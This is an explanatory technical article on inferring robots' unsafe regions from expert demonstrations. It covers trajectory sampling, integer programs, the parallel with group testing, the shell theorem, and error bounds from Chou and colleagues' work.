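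Chou and colleagues learn more from each sample by varying a *sub-trajectory*, a short stretch of the demonstration, and holding the rest fixed. If only one waypoint moves, the expert visited all the other states safely, so the new waypoint must be the unsafe one. A label like this can rule out half of the possible sets. In the two-step example, every waypoint inside the disc that respects the step limit must be unsafe for this reason.

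The dynamics do not always let the learner change a single waypoint. For example, if a vehicle's controls set its acceleration, the learner can try to change one waypoint by choosing two controls along each axis, one for the step before the waypoint and one for the step after. But the vehicle must rejoin the demonstration at the right position and speed, and only the expert's own pair of controls achieves both. The learner has to vary the controls over at least three steps, so two waypoints move together and either could be the unsafe one.

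Chou and colleagues prove that the learner can sample alternatives only if the dynamics leave at least one state free to move. The 2019 pushing experiment is a difficult case because the arm has so little control over the block's motion. Chou and colleagues could not sample short stretches at all, so they used longer alternatives and assumed that the unsafe set was a box.

#### When a cheaper stretch means a cheaper trip

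The learner can vary one stretch of the demonstration, hold the rest fixed, and compare the costs of the complete trajectories. Sampling only the stretch and comparing the costs of its two versions is faster because there are fewer numbers to vary, but it requires the cost to be *strictly monotone*.

Let h(c, x, u) be the running cost after a vehicle that has already spent c applies control u in state x. The cost is strictly monotone if

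c₁ < c₂ implies h(c₁, x, u) < h(c₂, x, u)

for every state and control. In other words, later steps can't cancel out an earlier saving. Costs that add up from step to step, such as distance and time, satisfy this condition.

If a trip's cost is the highest speed it reaches, a cheaper stretch doesn't always make the whole trip cheaper. For example, if the next step is at speed 3, the running cost becomes 3 whether the highest speed so far was 1 or 2. The learner might find a stretch with a lower top speed than the expert's and label it unsafe, even though the whole trip's top speed stays the same. As with equal-cost paths, the expert had no reason to prefer the alternative.

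With other costs, an alternative that improves one stretch can make the whole trip worse. Suppose a driver wants a steady ride and minimises the difference between the highest and lowest speeds. The demonstration has speeds of 4 and 6 on the stretch and 5 everywhere else, so the difference is 2. Replacing the stretch with one driven at a constant speed of 2 reduces the difference within it to 0, but raises the difference over the whole trip to 3. The driver would therefore have rejected this alternative even on an empty road.

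### How long sampling takes

Chou and colleagues ran all the experiments in the journal version on a four-core 2017 laptop. They report these approximate figures:

| Experiment | Trajectories sampled | Sampling time | Time to recover the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle that chooses each step directly | 300,000 | 11.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Vehicle controlled by acceleration | 150,000 | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
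| Dubins' car | 10,000 | 2 hours | 4 minutes |
| Dubins' car with a human driver | 10,000 | 1 hour | 2 minutes |
| Dubins' car on hilly ground | 10,000 | 30 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Seven-joint arm, optimal demonstrations | 250,000 | 12.5 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 10,000 | 8.5 minutes | 11.9 seconds |

The simplest vehicle yielded about 435 trajectories per second and the Dubins' car about 1.4, so sampling was roughly 300 times slower for the car. A newer computer would shorten all the times but wouldn't remove the gap. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the gap, since the quadrotor's state has twelve dimensions and the Dubins' car's has only three.

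Chou and colleagues say that sampling tends to be slow when the dynamics are highly constrained, because the set of cheaper alternatives can then be "thin". Most directions lead out of a thin set almost immediately, so hit-and-run has to take very small steps. This makes its samples close together as well as slow to produce, and ten thousand of them may give the learner little more information than a few hundred would.

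With too few samples on a grid, the learner usually misses some unsafe cells rather than marking safe ones as unsafe. In the Dubins' car experiment, the learner identified less of the lower part of the obstacle because the starts and goals of most demonstrations made it hard to sample trajectories through that area. The sampler's output doesn't show when this happens, because if it contains no cheaper alternative through a cell, there may be none, or the sampler may not have run for long enough.

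Taking more samples also makes the next stage harder. In the 2019 conference paper, Chou and colleagues note that the number of integer variables in their program grows linearly with the number of trajectories, and they suggest learning constraints without extensive sampling as future work. When they fit boxes to a U-shaped obstacle in the journal version, they sample 100,000 trajectories but use only 125 of them to recover the constraint.

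### Doing without samples

A year later, in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, the same researchers (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) proposed a method that needs no samples, objecting that "sampling unsafe trajectories can be difficult for systems with complicated dynamics". The method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that a trajectory must satisfy if no small change can improve it. Roughly, wherever a small change would lower the cost, some constraint must be blocking it.

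In the two-step example, moving the demonstrator's waypoint down from (2,1) would lower the cost at a rate of 4 per unit of distance. Both steps are shorter than 2.5, so none of the known constraints prevents this. The learner can therefore infer from the demonstration alone that the unsafe set must have an edge at (2,1), and that the edge must be horizontal there if it is smooth.

However, the KKT conditions only describe what happens right next to the demonstration, so they give no direct evidence about (2,0), in the middle of the disc. A sampled alternative through that point shows that it is unsafe. The 2020 method fills in the rest by assuming that the unsafe set has a particular form, such as a union of boxes, and finding parameters that fit. Its advantage is that it can learn from demonstrations that are only locally optimal, and can do so when the cost function is known only up to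 some parameters.

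## Recovering guaranteed-unsafe cells by integer programming

After sampling, the learner has demonstrations, in which every cell is safe, and cheaper alternatives, in which at least one cell is unsafe. It has to find the unsafe sets that fit all of them. Chou and colleagues write this as an integer program, in which a solver looks for whole numbers that satisfy a list of equations and inequalities.

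### The program

Each cell z has a variable O(z), which is 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The solver looks for values that meet two conditions:

- For every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0.
- For every cheaper alternative, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

A sum of zeros and ones is 0 only if every term is 0, so the first condition marks every demonstrated cell as safe. The second condition requires each trajectory labelled unsafe to contain at least one unsafe cell. The program has no objective function, so any assignment that meets the conditions is a solution, and the set of solutions is the version space.

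On the five-by-two grid, demonstration B passes through (2,2), (3,2) and (4,2), and the only cheaper alternative is the straight path along row 1. The whole program is

O(1,1) + O(2,2) + O(3,2) + O(4,2) + O(5,1) = 0

O(1,1) + O(2,1) + O(3,1) + O(4,1) + O(5,1) ≥ 1.

The first line fixes five variables at 0, including those for the start and goal, so the second line reduces to O(2,1) + O(3,1) + O(4,1) ≥ 1. This gives the 28 consistent sets counted earlier.

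With demonstration A, the variables for (2,1) and (4,1) are also 0. The second line reduces to O(3,1) ≥ 1, which gives the 16 sets. Without the label, each demonstration would leave 32 sets.

### Forcing a cell to be safe

A solver can return a solution that fits the data but is wrong. After demonstration B, for example, it might return the set containing only (2,1). The learner can therefore be sure only of the guaranteed-unsafe cells, which have the value 1 in every solution.

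Listing every solution could take as long as trying all 2^G assignments, so Chou and colleagues use a quicker test. To test a cell z, they add the condition O(z) = 0 and use the solver to check whether any solution remains. If none does, z is guaranteed unsafe. If one does, that solution is an unsafe set that fits all the data but excludes z. They repeat this for every cell that no demonstration has visited, which takes at most G integer programs that can run in parallel.

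After demonstration A, adding O(3,1) = 0 contradicts O(3,1) ≥ 1, so (3,1) is guaranteed unsafe. After demonstration B, adding O(3,1) = 0 still allows a solution with O(2,1) = 1. Each of the other unvisited cells can also be set to 0 without contradiction, so no cell is guaranteed unsafe.

The guarantee depends on the true unsafe set being one of the solutions. If the premises of the inference hold and every cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, the true set meets both conditions. Any cell that is 1 in every solution must then be unsafe.

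The opposite test, forcing an unvisited cell to be unsafe, never produces a contradiction on a plain grid, because changing a 0 to a 1 only makes it easier for a sum to reach 1. So the learner can be sure a cell is safe only if a demonstration has visited it.

### Why a scan is enough on a plain grid

On a plain grid, where the learner assumes nothing about how one cell relates to another, the test doesn't need a solver at all.

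To test whether cell z is guaranteed unsafe, the learner can mark z and all the visited cells as safe and every other cell as unsafe. Any other assignment that keeps those cells safe has fewer unsafe cells, so it can't satisfy a label that this one fails. If this assignment is not a solution, no solution has z safe, so z is guaranteed unsafe.

The assignment fails only if it leaves some cheaper alternative with no unsafe cell. Demonstrations must then have visited every cell on that alternative except z. The alternative must include z, because one made up entirely of visited cells would contradict the demonstrations and leave the program with no solution. So a cell is guaranteed unsafe exactly when it is the only unvisited cell on some cheaper alternative.

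The learner can find all such cells as follows:

1. Mark every cell that a demonstration visits as safe.
2. For each cheaper alternative, list the cells that are not marked.
3. If the list contains exactly one cell, record that cell as guaranteed unsafe.

One pass is enough, because finding an unsafe cell does not narrow down any other list. Chou and colleagues also note in the journal version that, on a grid, only learning that a cell is safe can imply that another cell is unsafe. They still describe the test as a series of integer programs. In their simplest experiment, which has a 40-by-40 grid and 300,000 sampled trajectories, their test could require well over a thousand programs, each with up to 300,000 inequalities, whereas the scan reads the trajectories once.

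The learner should keep the alternatives with two or more suspects, since a later demonstration may clear all but one of them.

Statisticians use the same rule in *group testing*, where they look for a few defective items by testing many at a time. A laboratory might mix blood samples from twenty people and run one test, which is positive if anybody in the pool is infected. Here, cells correspond to people, demonstrations to negative pools, and cheaper alternatives to positive pools. *Group Testing* (2019) describes the "definite defectives" algorithm, in which an item must be defective if every other item in a positive pool containing it has also appeared in a negative pool.

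The assignment that marks every unvisited cell as unsafe also has a counterpart in group testing, the COMP algorithm, which declares every item defective unless it appears in a negative pool. *The capacity of Bernoulli nonadaptive group testing* (2015) explains that this gives the unique largest defective set that fits the tests.

The logic of pooled testing carries over to robots, but results about how many tests are needed do not, because they often assume that the statistician fills the pools at random. Each of the learner's pools must be a trajectory that the vehicle could follow at a lower cost than the expert's.

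### Settling demonstration B

The second drive suggested earlier, from (2,1) to (4,1) by way of (3,2), adds the condition

O(2,1) + O(3,2) + O(4,1) = 0.

The label from demonstration B now reduces to O(3,1) ≥ 1, and the number of consistent sets falls from 28 to 4. These sets differ only in the corner cells (1,2) and (5,2), which neither driver visited.

The second drive also had a shorter alternative, straight through (3,1), with length 2 instead of 2.83. Since (3,1) is the only cell on that path that might be unsafe, the path's unsafe label would have been enough by itself to show that (3,1) is unsafe.

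But a demonstration can help without producing a label. Suppose a second driver goes from (2,1) to (2,2) and a third from (4,1) to (4,2). Each trip is a single step with no cheaper alternative, but the two trips show that (2,1) and (4,1) are safe. Only an unsafe (3,1) can then explain the first driver's detour.

### The published 5-by-5 example

Chou and colleagues count the unsafe sets consistent with the demonstrations on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle. The demonstrator can move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally, and minimises path length. The researchers list every shorter alternative, so the counts don't depend on sampling. Before the first demonstration, there are 2^25 possible unsafe sets, about 34 million.

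| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent sets, using safety alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Consistent sets, adding the unsafe labels | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

Most of the reduction due to the labels comes from the first two demonstrations. The third and fourth each visit two new cells, which divides the upper count by four. Each also divides the lower count by exactly four, so their labels rule out nothing further.

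After four demonstrations, eight cells remain unvisited. Six of them are unsafe in all three remaining sets, so they are guaranteed unsafe. The other two are the uncertain pair mentioned earlier, and both are actually part of the obstacle. The demonstrators have therefore driven over every safe cell on the grid, but the learner still can't determine the obstacle's shape.

Another demonstration would not help, because no cheaper alternative can single out one of the two cells, and no safe demonstration can show that either is safe when both are unsafe. *Group testing algorithms* (2013) calls a defective item *masked* if every positive test that includes it also includes another defective item, and here each of the two cells masks the other.

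The obstacle's geometry and the cost function limit what the learner can infer here, and a better solver would find the same three sets.

### Choosing one unsafe set

A robot usually needs a single map to plan with. If it avoids only the guaranteed-unsafe cells, it might drive through the two uncertain cells on the five-by-five grid. Avoiding every unvisited cell would leave it very little room to move after only a few demonstrations.

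Chou and colleagues also let the learner choose among the consistent sets by preference. They add an *energy function*, which gives each possible unsafe set a number, and ask the solver for the consistent set with the lowest energy. In their experiments, the energy is

E = Σ (O(z) − O(z′))²,

where the sum runs over each cell z and each of its neighbours z′ above, below, left and right. Each term is 1 if one cell is safe and its neighbour is not, and 0 otherwise. The energy is therefore proportional to the length of the boundary between safe and unsafe cells, and the solver favours compact obstacles with few holes.

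The scan can't do this, because it checks one alternative at a time and the energy depends on the whole map. With all the demonstrations, this version recovers the U-shaped obstacle in the simplest experiment without error, and has almost no error with the Dubins' car.

However, the preferred set is not guaranteed to be correct, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge. On the five-by-two grid after demonstration A, the lowest-energy set contains only (3,1), which is correct. After demonstration B, the sets containing only (2,1), only (3,1) and only (4,1) tie for the lowest energy. If the solver returns the set with (2,1) or the set with (4,1), a robot using it may drive through (3,1).

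The preference can also fail without a tie. The solver marks an isolated unsafe cell as safe if it lies in an area that no demonstration or cheaper alternative has reached, because marking it unsafe would add four edges to the boundary without satisfying any label. The solver makes the opposite error on an unvisited safe cell, such as a narrow parking bay, that has guaranteed-unsafe cells on three sides and a safe cell on the fourth. It marks this cell unsafe because doing so shortens the boundary.

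#### The smallest unsafe set

A simpler rule is to prefer the set with the fewest unsafe cells. Each cheaper alternative gives a list of cells, at least one of which must be unsafe, so the learner needs the smallest set that includes at least one cell from every list. This is the *hitting-set problem*, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly.

The scan sometimes finds the smallest set of unsafe cells consistent with the labels. If every cheaper alternative passes through a guaranteed-unsafe cell, the guaranteed-unsafe cells satisfy all the labels on their own. Every consistent set must contain them, so no smaller set exists. *Group Testing* proves the equivalent result for definite defectives.

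If some alternatives remain unexplained, the learner has to choose more cells. Suppose three remain, with suspects {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, d}. No cell is guaranteed unsafe, since either a alone or b, c and d together could explain all three. The smallest unsafe set that explains them is {a}. *On the optimality of some group testing algorithms* (2017) analyses SCOMP, a group-testing algorithm that starts from the definite defectives and adds one item at a time until every positive test is explained. This avoids an exhaustive search, but such approaches can select more items than necessary.

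The smallest consistent set is a poor choice for safety. On the five-by-five grid after four demonstrations, two sets tie for the smallest, with seven cells each, and both leave out a cell that is unsafe. The true obstacle is the largest of the three consistent sets. In this case, a cautious robot that simply avoided every unvisited cell would have avoided the same cells.

### How the grid grows

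Chou and colleagues call the grid the largest shortcoming of their method. With 40 cells along each axis, a constraint on two coordinates needs 1,600 cells and a constraint on three needs 64,000. In the robot arm experiment, the constraint applies to the position and orientation of the end of the arm, which together have six coordinates and would need about 4.1 billion cells.

Replacing the integer programs with a scan would save computing time, but the learner would still need far too much data. On a plain grid, each cheaper alternative can prove at most one cell unsafe. The researchers sampled 250,000 trajectories for the arm. Even if each had identified a different cell, they would have covered about 0.006% of that grid, leaving the learner with no information about most of the rest.

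A coarser grid has fewer cells, but more of them will be partly safe and partly unsafe. A constraint space with fewer dimensions is a better solution, when one exists. For the robot on hilly ground, Chou and colleagues only have to divide a single axis of steepness values into 30 intervals, and they recover the threshold exactly from one demonstration.

### Constraints with a known shape

If the learner knows the general shape of the unsafe set, it can replace the cells with a few unknown numbers. A box in two dimensions needs four, one for each side, and a box in six dimensions needs only twelve. Every point on a demonstration must still lie outside the box, and at least one point on each cheaper alternative must still lie inside.

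Knowing the shape of the unsafe set also lets the learner use evidence about one cell to infer something about another. If the learner knows that the unsafe set on the five-by-two grid is a single rectangle of cells, only six of the 28 sets remain after demonstration B, each an unbroken stretch of cells between (2,1) and (4,1). The corner cells (1,2) and (5,2) are now guaranteed safe, although nobody has visited them, because any rectangle that contained one of them and blocked the straight path would also include cells that the driver used.

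The scan is no longer enough when the learner knows something about the obstacle's shape. Suppose the obstacle covers (2,1) and (3,1), and the learner knows that it is a rectangle at least two cells wide. Demonstration B is still optimal and leaves the same three suspects, so the scan finds nothing. But every possible rectangle contains (3,1), so that cell is guaranteed unsafe. The proof behind the scan relied on marking all the other unvisited cells as unsafe, which the known shape does not allow.

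#### Writing the shape into the program

The new program has to express "at least one of these points is inside" when the position of the box is itself unknown. Chou and colleagues do this with a standard device called the big-M method. In one dimension, the box is an interval from l to u. Each point k_i on a cheaper alternative has a switch b_i, which is 0 or 1, and the conditions are

k_i ≤ u + M(1 − b_i)

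k_i ≥ l − M(1 − b_i)

b_1 + b_2 + … + b_T ≥ 1,

where M is a very large number. If b_i is 1, the terms with M disappear and the point must lie inside the interval. If b_i is 0, M makes both inequalities true wherever the point is. The last line requires at least one switch to be on. The points on demonstrations have switches too, one for each side of the box, and at least one of these must be on to show that the point lies beyond that side.

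This program grows with the number of samples because each trajectory adds its own switches. The grid program has one variable per cell, regardless of the number of trajectories.

To find out what is certain about a point, the learner again adds a condition and checks whether a solution remains. The condition can now require either that the point is safe or that it is unsafe, so the learner can classify each point as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or undecided.

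The learner can't test every point in a continuous space, but with boxes it doesn't have to. The intersection of overlapping boxes is itself a box, so the guaranteed-unsafe region is one too. Starting from a point inside it, the learner can locate each side by binary search, halving the range of possible positions at every step. For other shapes, the learner solves another program to find how far the guarantee extends around a chosen point.

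In the journal version, Chou and colleagues repeat the experiment with the U-shaped obstacle, this time specifying that the obstacle is made of three boxes. With this information, the learner recovers the obstacle exactly from six of the original eleven demonstrations.

The number of boxes needed may be unknown. In the 2019 conference paper, Chou and colleagues add boxes one at a time until the program has a solution. They also tested this method on a diagonal obstacle, which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. Fitting the first demonstration took three boxes, and fitting all four took six.

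This procedure can stop too early. With two boxes, the learner can explain the first few demonstrations around the U, but it marks some safe space as unsafe. Chou and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold if the learner allows at least as many boxes as the true unsafe set requires. The learner can't confirm from the data that it has allowed enough, because part of the obstacle may not have affected any demonstration.

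### A similar program in DEMONSTRATE

*DEMONSTRATE*, the 2025 system for controlling a robot arm through language, solves a program of this kind. A language model breaks a command such as "stack all cubes" into sub-tasks, and the system plans each movement by minimising a cost subject to constraints, both of which it learns from demonstrations.

Chou and colleagues assume that the learner knows the cost, but *DEMONSTRATE* has to estimate it first. It therefore needs two sets of demonstrations for each sub-task. In the first set, the unsafe region doesn't affect the best trajectory, so the learner can infer the cost without accounting for the constraint. In the second, the demonstrator has to avoid the region, and the learner uses the estimated cost to look for lower-cost trajectories.

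To find these alternatives, the learner simulates random inputs and keeps the trajectories that cost less than the demonstration. The researchers say they follow the 2019 conference paper but do not describe hit-and-run sampling. Independent random inputs do not build on the demonstration, and most long sequences of them would probably cost more than a near-optimal demonstration. The learner has no separate goal condition to check, because the planner has no fixed end point and relies on the cost to bring the arm to its target.

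The program then looks for parameters ρ of a constraint function g. In this case, g is zero or negative where the robot is safe:

- g ≤ 0 at every point of every demonstration.
- g > 0 at one or more points of every cheaper alternative.

The researchers solve the problem with satisfiability modulo convex optimisation, which combines a search over true-or-false choices with convex optimisation. Chou and colleagues had suggested the same technique for unsafe sets built from convex pieces.

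The description of *DEMONSTRATE* calls the learned region an over-approximation of the unsafe one, meaning it should cover all of the unsafe region and perhaps some safe space. The program doesn't ensure this, because it accepts any ρ that fits the data, including one that makes the region too small. The system doesn't then test which points are unsafe for every possible ρ. Errors in the estimated cost can also produce false labels.

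The researchers trained the system on 20 simulated demonstrations for each of 90 sub-tasks and ran each of four test tasks 50 times. Collisions caused 0% to 10% of runs to fail, depending on the task, compared with 2% to 22% for *NARRATE*, an earlier system in which a language model writes the cost and constraints directly. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learned constraint, because the two systems also obtain their costs differently.

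## How much of the unsafe set can be learned

Even if all five premises hold and every demonstration is optimal, the learner may be unable to prove that most of an obstacle is unsafe, however many demonstrations it has. On a badly chosen grid, it may also wrongly label a safe cell as guaranteed unsafe.

### The shell theorem

Let Δx be the furthest that the vehicle can move in one time step. Chou and colleagues prove that, on a plain grid, the learner can only guarantee that a state is unsafe if it lies within Δx of the boundary of the unsafe set. They state this with the *signed distance* sd(x, A), which is the distance from x to the boundary of A, with a minus sign if x is inside A. Every state x that the learner can guarantee to be unsafe satisfies

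−Δx ≤ sd(x, A) ≤ 0.

They call this outer layer of the unsafe set the *Δx shell*.

The proof uses the fact that a guaranteed-unsafe cell must be the only unvisited cell on some cheaper alternative:

- Suppose the learner has proved that x is unsafe. Then some cheaper alternative passes through x, and demonstrations have visited every other cell on it.
- The alternative starts somewhere safe, so it enters x's cell from a safe state y. Take x to be the first state in that cell.
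- The vehicle moves from y to x in one step, so they are at most Δx apart.
- The straight line from y to x starts outside A and ends inside it, so it crosses the boundary. The crossing point is no further from x than y is, so x is within Δx of the boundary.

The learner marks whole cells, so its marks can extend deeper than Δx by up to the size of a cell.

More data can't overcome this limit. In the 2019 conference paper, a state counts as learnable if some set of demonstrations and sampled alternatives, even an infinite one, would prove it unsafe.

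Suppose the obstacle is a building 4 units square and the vehicle moves at most 0.5 units per step. The shell is the outer half unit of the building, which covers 7 of its 16 square units, or 44%. The other 9 square units could be solid or a safe courtyard. No driver could reach the courtyard without landing in the shell at some step, so no demonstration would visit it. Any cheaper alternative that went that deep would also have a state in the shell, which would be enough to explain its unsafe label.

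If a vehicle's controls set each step directly, Δx is the maximum step length. For other linear dynamics, the learner can calculate Δx by maximising ‖Px + Qu − x‖ over the permitted states and controls. If the controls set the vehicle's acceleration, Δx depends on its top speed.

### More frequent recording

At a speed of 1, a car travels 1 unit between points recorded one second apart, so the shell is 1 unit deep. If the learner uses ten points per second, the shell is 0.1 units deep. In continuous time, Δx shrinks to zero, and Chou and colleagues show that the learner can then guarantee only that the boundary itself is unsafe.

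Recording trajectories in more detail makes it harder to prove that any particular position is unsafe. A car entering an obstacle passes through a series of unsafe positions. A coarse recording might contain one of them where a fine one contains ten, and any of the ten could be the reason the trajectory is unsafe.

This result is less strict on a grid, because each cell has some width. Even a continuous path can clip the edge of an obstacle and pass through only one unvisited cell. The learner can therefore prove that cells in the obstacle's outermost layer are unsafe, but it can't prove this for cells deeper inside.

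### Straight edges and corners

The shell is only an upper limit on what can be learned. On the five-by-five grid with the U-shaped obstacle, the two cells whose safety no demonstration can determine are both in the shell. How much of the shell is learnable depends on the cost function, and path length is a particularly uninformative one. Chou and colleagues point out that if a stretch of a demonstration is straight, no shorter alternative exists. They also report that the learner can't guarantee that cells near the long straight edges of a U-shaped obstacle are unsafe.

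To see why, take a vehicle that moves at most 0.5 per step and minimises the sum of the squared step lengths, as in their U-shape experiment. Suppose a cheaper alternative goes from a to p to b, and p is its only unsafe state. Let m be the midpoint between a and b. By ordinary geometry,

|a − p|² + |p − b|² = |a − m|² + |m − b|² + 2|p − m|².

The vehicle could therefore save money by stopping at m instead of p, and neither step would exceed the limit. If m were safe, the new trajectory would be safe and cost less than the demonstration, which is impossible because the demonstration is optimal. So m must be unsafe too.

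Along a straight wall, a and b are on the same side, so their midpoint is also on that side and is safe. The learner can't guarantee that any cell there is unsafe, unless the wall is thin enough for the vehicle to cross in two steps. The inside corners of a U have the same problem, because the midpoint between two nearby safe positions in the corner is also safe.

At an outside corner, though, a and b can be on either side, with their midpoint inside the obstacle. But p must then be within 0.5 of both walls that meet at the corner. In the square building, only four small squares with a total area of 1 meet this condition. Ignoring the width of the cells, the learner can identify at most about 6% of the building as guaranteed unsafe.

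The 2020 method by Chou and colleagues, which is based on the KKT conditions, has the same difficulty with straight edges. When a vehicle drives straight along a wall in equal steps, no small change to the trajectory would lower its cost, even if the wall were not there. The demonstration therefore satisfies the KKT conditions with or without the wall.

Other cost functions would reveal more. Suppose a vehicle is surveying a pipe that runs under the building, parallel to one wall, and its cost is the sum of its waypoints' squared distances from the pipe. The lowest-cost safe path runs along the wall. Moving any single waypoint into the building would bring it closer to the pipe and lower the cost, so the learner could prove cells unsafe along the full length of the wall. The 2018 paper suggests studying which cost functions are most informative as future work.

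### Vehicles with little freedom

The learner needs alternatives that the vehicle could follow, so restrictive dynamics also reduce what the learner can prove. In the earlier two-step example, a step limit of 2.5 lets the vehicle use about 54% of the disc of cheaper waypoints. If the limit were about 2.24, just enough for the demonstrator's own steps, the vehicle could use only about 20%.

In the extreme case, only one trajectory reaches the goal in the available number of steps, and the learner can prove nothing. With a step limit of exactly 2, for instance, the vehicle would have to go straight to the goal through (2,0).

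When two waypoints have to move together, as they do for a vehicle controlled by acceleration, the learner can prove that one is unsafe only after another demonstration shows that the other is safe. This may be impossible if the constraint space includes speed. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop hasn't hit anything yet, but no demonstration will show that its state is safe because no expert will ever enter that state.

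A later paper on inverse constraint learning argues that these methods recover the states where failure has become inevitable, rather than the states where it has already happened. On a plain grid that includes speed, the learner can't separate the two, because no safe demonstration visits either. Every alternative that hits the wall at high speed first passes through states where the crash is already inevitable, and the learner can never rule out that those states belong to the unsafe set. A grid with only position does better here, because a slower driver can show that the ground in front of the wall is safe.

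According to the later paper, the states from which failure is inevitable also depend on the dynamics of the system that provided the data. An unsafe region learned from cars with weak brakes would be too large for a car with strong brakes. Using a region learned from cars with strong brakes on a car with weak ones would be dangerous, because the region would leave out some states from which that car can't avoid failure.

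### Knowing the shape

The shell theorem applies only to a plain grid. If the learner knows the general shape of the unsafe set, it can also infer unsafe states deeper than the shell. Chou and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case. The learner can guarantee that a state is unsafe only if the state belongs to every set of the assumed form that contains the whole shell and avoids all the demonstrations.

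The learner's conclusion about the building's interior comes entirely from the shape it assumes. If it knows that the building is a single box, it can in principle guarantee that the whole building is unsafe, because any box that contains the shell also contains the middle. But if it allows up to four boxes, they could be four walls around a courtyard, and the middle is uncertain again.

Allowing more boxes reduces the risk that they can't represent the true obstacle, but it also reduces how much the learner can guarantee.

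### When a guaranteed cell is safe

Chou and colleagues identify two conditions that together ensure that every guaranteed-unsafe cell really is unsafe:

1. No cell is partly safe and partly unsafe.
2. The stored trajectory has at least one point in every cell that it passes through.

For a discrete-time system they need only the first, because only the stored points affect safety.

The five-by-two grid shows what can happen when the first condition fails. Suppose the learner's map is too coarse and treats (3,1) and (3,2) as one cell, although only (3,1) is unsafe. Demonstration B passes through (3,2), so the learner marks the whole cell safe. The straight path is still labeled unsafe, so the learner concludes that (2,1) or (4,1) must be unsafe. A second driver then takes one step from (4,1) to (4,2), which shows that (4,1) is safe. The learner now declares (2,1) guaranteed unsafe, although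 it is safe.

Breaking the second condition has the same effect. Suppose the learner uses the original grid but the vehicle moves continuously. The learner stores the straight path as points in (1,1), (2,1), (4,1) and (5,1), with none in (3,1). After demonstration B, the only candidate unsafe cells are again (2,1) and (4,1), and the second driver's trip leaves only (2,1).

In both cases the real obstacle has dropped off the list of suspects, so the learner attributes the label to whatever remains.

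A later driver who went through (2,1) would expose the mistake, because the program would then have no solution. Chou and colleagues discard the unsafe trajectory that caused the conflict. They report that, in practice, false guarantees disappear as demonstrations accumulate. But such a conflict can also mean that one of the premises is false, and a learner that automatically discards the trajectory would not detect this.

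For discrete time, the 2018 paper required the unsafe set to be at least Δx thick everywhere. The journal version instead requires that no grid cell be partly safe. The new condition makes more sense, since an obstacle of any thickness can share a cell with safe ground.

### How far away the mistakes can be

When the conditions fail, a weaker guarantee remains. The learner's guaranteed-unsafe cells all lie within some distance of the true unsafe set. Chou and colleagues call this a *padded* set, and the amount of padding depends on two quantities:

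- R* is the radius of the smallest circle (or ball) that can contain the largest grid cell. For a square cell, this is half the diagonal.
- D* is the greatest distance between any two points on the same sampled stretch of trajectory, taking the largest value over all the samples.

For continuous-time systems, the journal version states these results:

| No cell partly safe | Every crossed cell has a stored point | Guaranteed-unsafe cells lie within |
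|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The true unsafe set |
| No | Yes | R* of it |
| No | No | D* + R* of it |

D* bounds the distance from a falsely marked cell to the unsafe set. Every cheaper alternative enters the unsafe set somewhere, and the falsely marked cell is on the same alternative. The distance between them therefore can't exceed the distance between the two points furthest apart on that alternative, plus an allowance for the size of the cell.

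The result for R* seems too strong. Suppose a corner of an obstacle just pokes into one corner of a cell. The learner correctly finds an unsafe point there, then marks the whole cell as unsafe, including the opposite corner, which is almost a full diagonal from the obstacle. The padding should therefore be at least 2R*. The researchers also report R* inconsistently, using half the diagonal for some experiments and the full diagonal for the double integrator, the vehicle controlled by acceleration.

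More importantly, the proof for R* covers only the partly unsafe cell, not the other cells to which its label may move. On a grid with seven columns instead of five, an obstacle in column 4 could lead the learner to mark (2,1) as unsafe by the same process. On a longer grid, the wrongly marked cell could be even further from the obstacle. D* covers this case because the wrongly marked cell and the obstacle are still on the same alternative.

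If the constraint is defined on a feature such as steepness, the learner has to convert distance into changes in that feature. Chou and colleagues multiply the padding by the feature's Lipschitz constant, the most the feature can change per unit of distance.

#### Padding as large as the scene

The padding is small in the U-shape experiment, where R* is 0.07 and the scene is 4 units wide. In the main Dubins' car experiment, D* is 7.85 and R* is 0.35, so the padding totals 8.2 in a scene 8 units square. Every point in that scene is within about 5.7 units of its centre. If any part of the obstacle is near the centre, the padded set covers the whole scene, and the theorem would still hold if the learner marked all of it as unsafe.

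The result for steepness is only slightly more useful. The true limit is 0.05 and D* is 0.04, so the learner could mark slopes down to 0.01 unsafe and still satisfy the guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that the bound is "quite conservative". They say the second condition is easy to satisfy if the cells are large enough, but their experiments ensure only the first.

The 2018 paper used a looser bound, multiplying the vehicle's top speed by the duration of the longest sampled stretch. The distance the car gets from any earlier point is a better measure, because a car that drives in a circle for ten seconds ends up close to where it started. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. The text gives the duration of the longest Dubins' car trajectory as 14.1 seconds, which at a speed of 1 means a padding of at least 14.1, but the parameter table lists 4.53.

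#### A mistake on the safe side

Information about the obstacle's shape can make a false guarantee more dangerous. In the earlier example of the continuous drive whose stored points miss (3,1), the learner wrongly infers that (2,1) is unsafe. If it is also told that the obstacle fills exactly one cell, it will label every other cell safe, including (3,1), where the obstacle really is.

This case seems to contradict the journal version's corollary that, when the learner knows the form of the constraint, the states it guarantees to be safe are safe even in continuous time. The proof assumes that the true obstacle is always one of the program's solutions. Here the true obstacle isn't a solution, because none of the stored points on the straight path lies inside it. The corollary holds if every crossing of the obstacle has a stored point inside it, and the discrete-time version of the theorem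 doesn't have this problem.

### The simulations

Chou and colleagues tested the grid method on three obstacle maps and one steepness limit, with demonstrators that the method treats as optimal. (A further experiment used human drivers.)

| | U-shaped obstacle | Two polygons | One polygon | Steepness limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Chooses each step | Controlled by acceleration | Dubins' car | Dubins' car |
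| Demonstrations | 11 | 5 | 15 | 1 |
| Cell width | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| False guarantees reported | None | None | Two cells | None |
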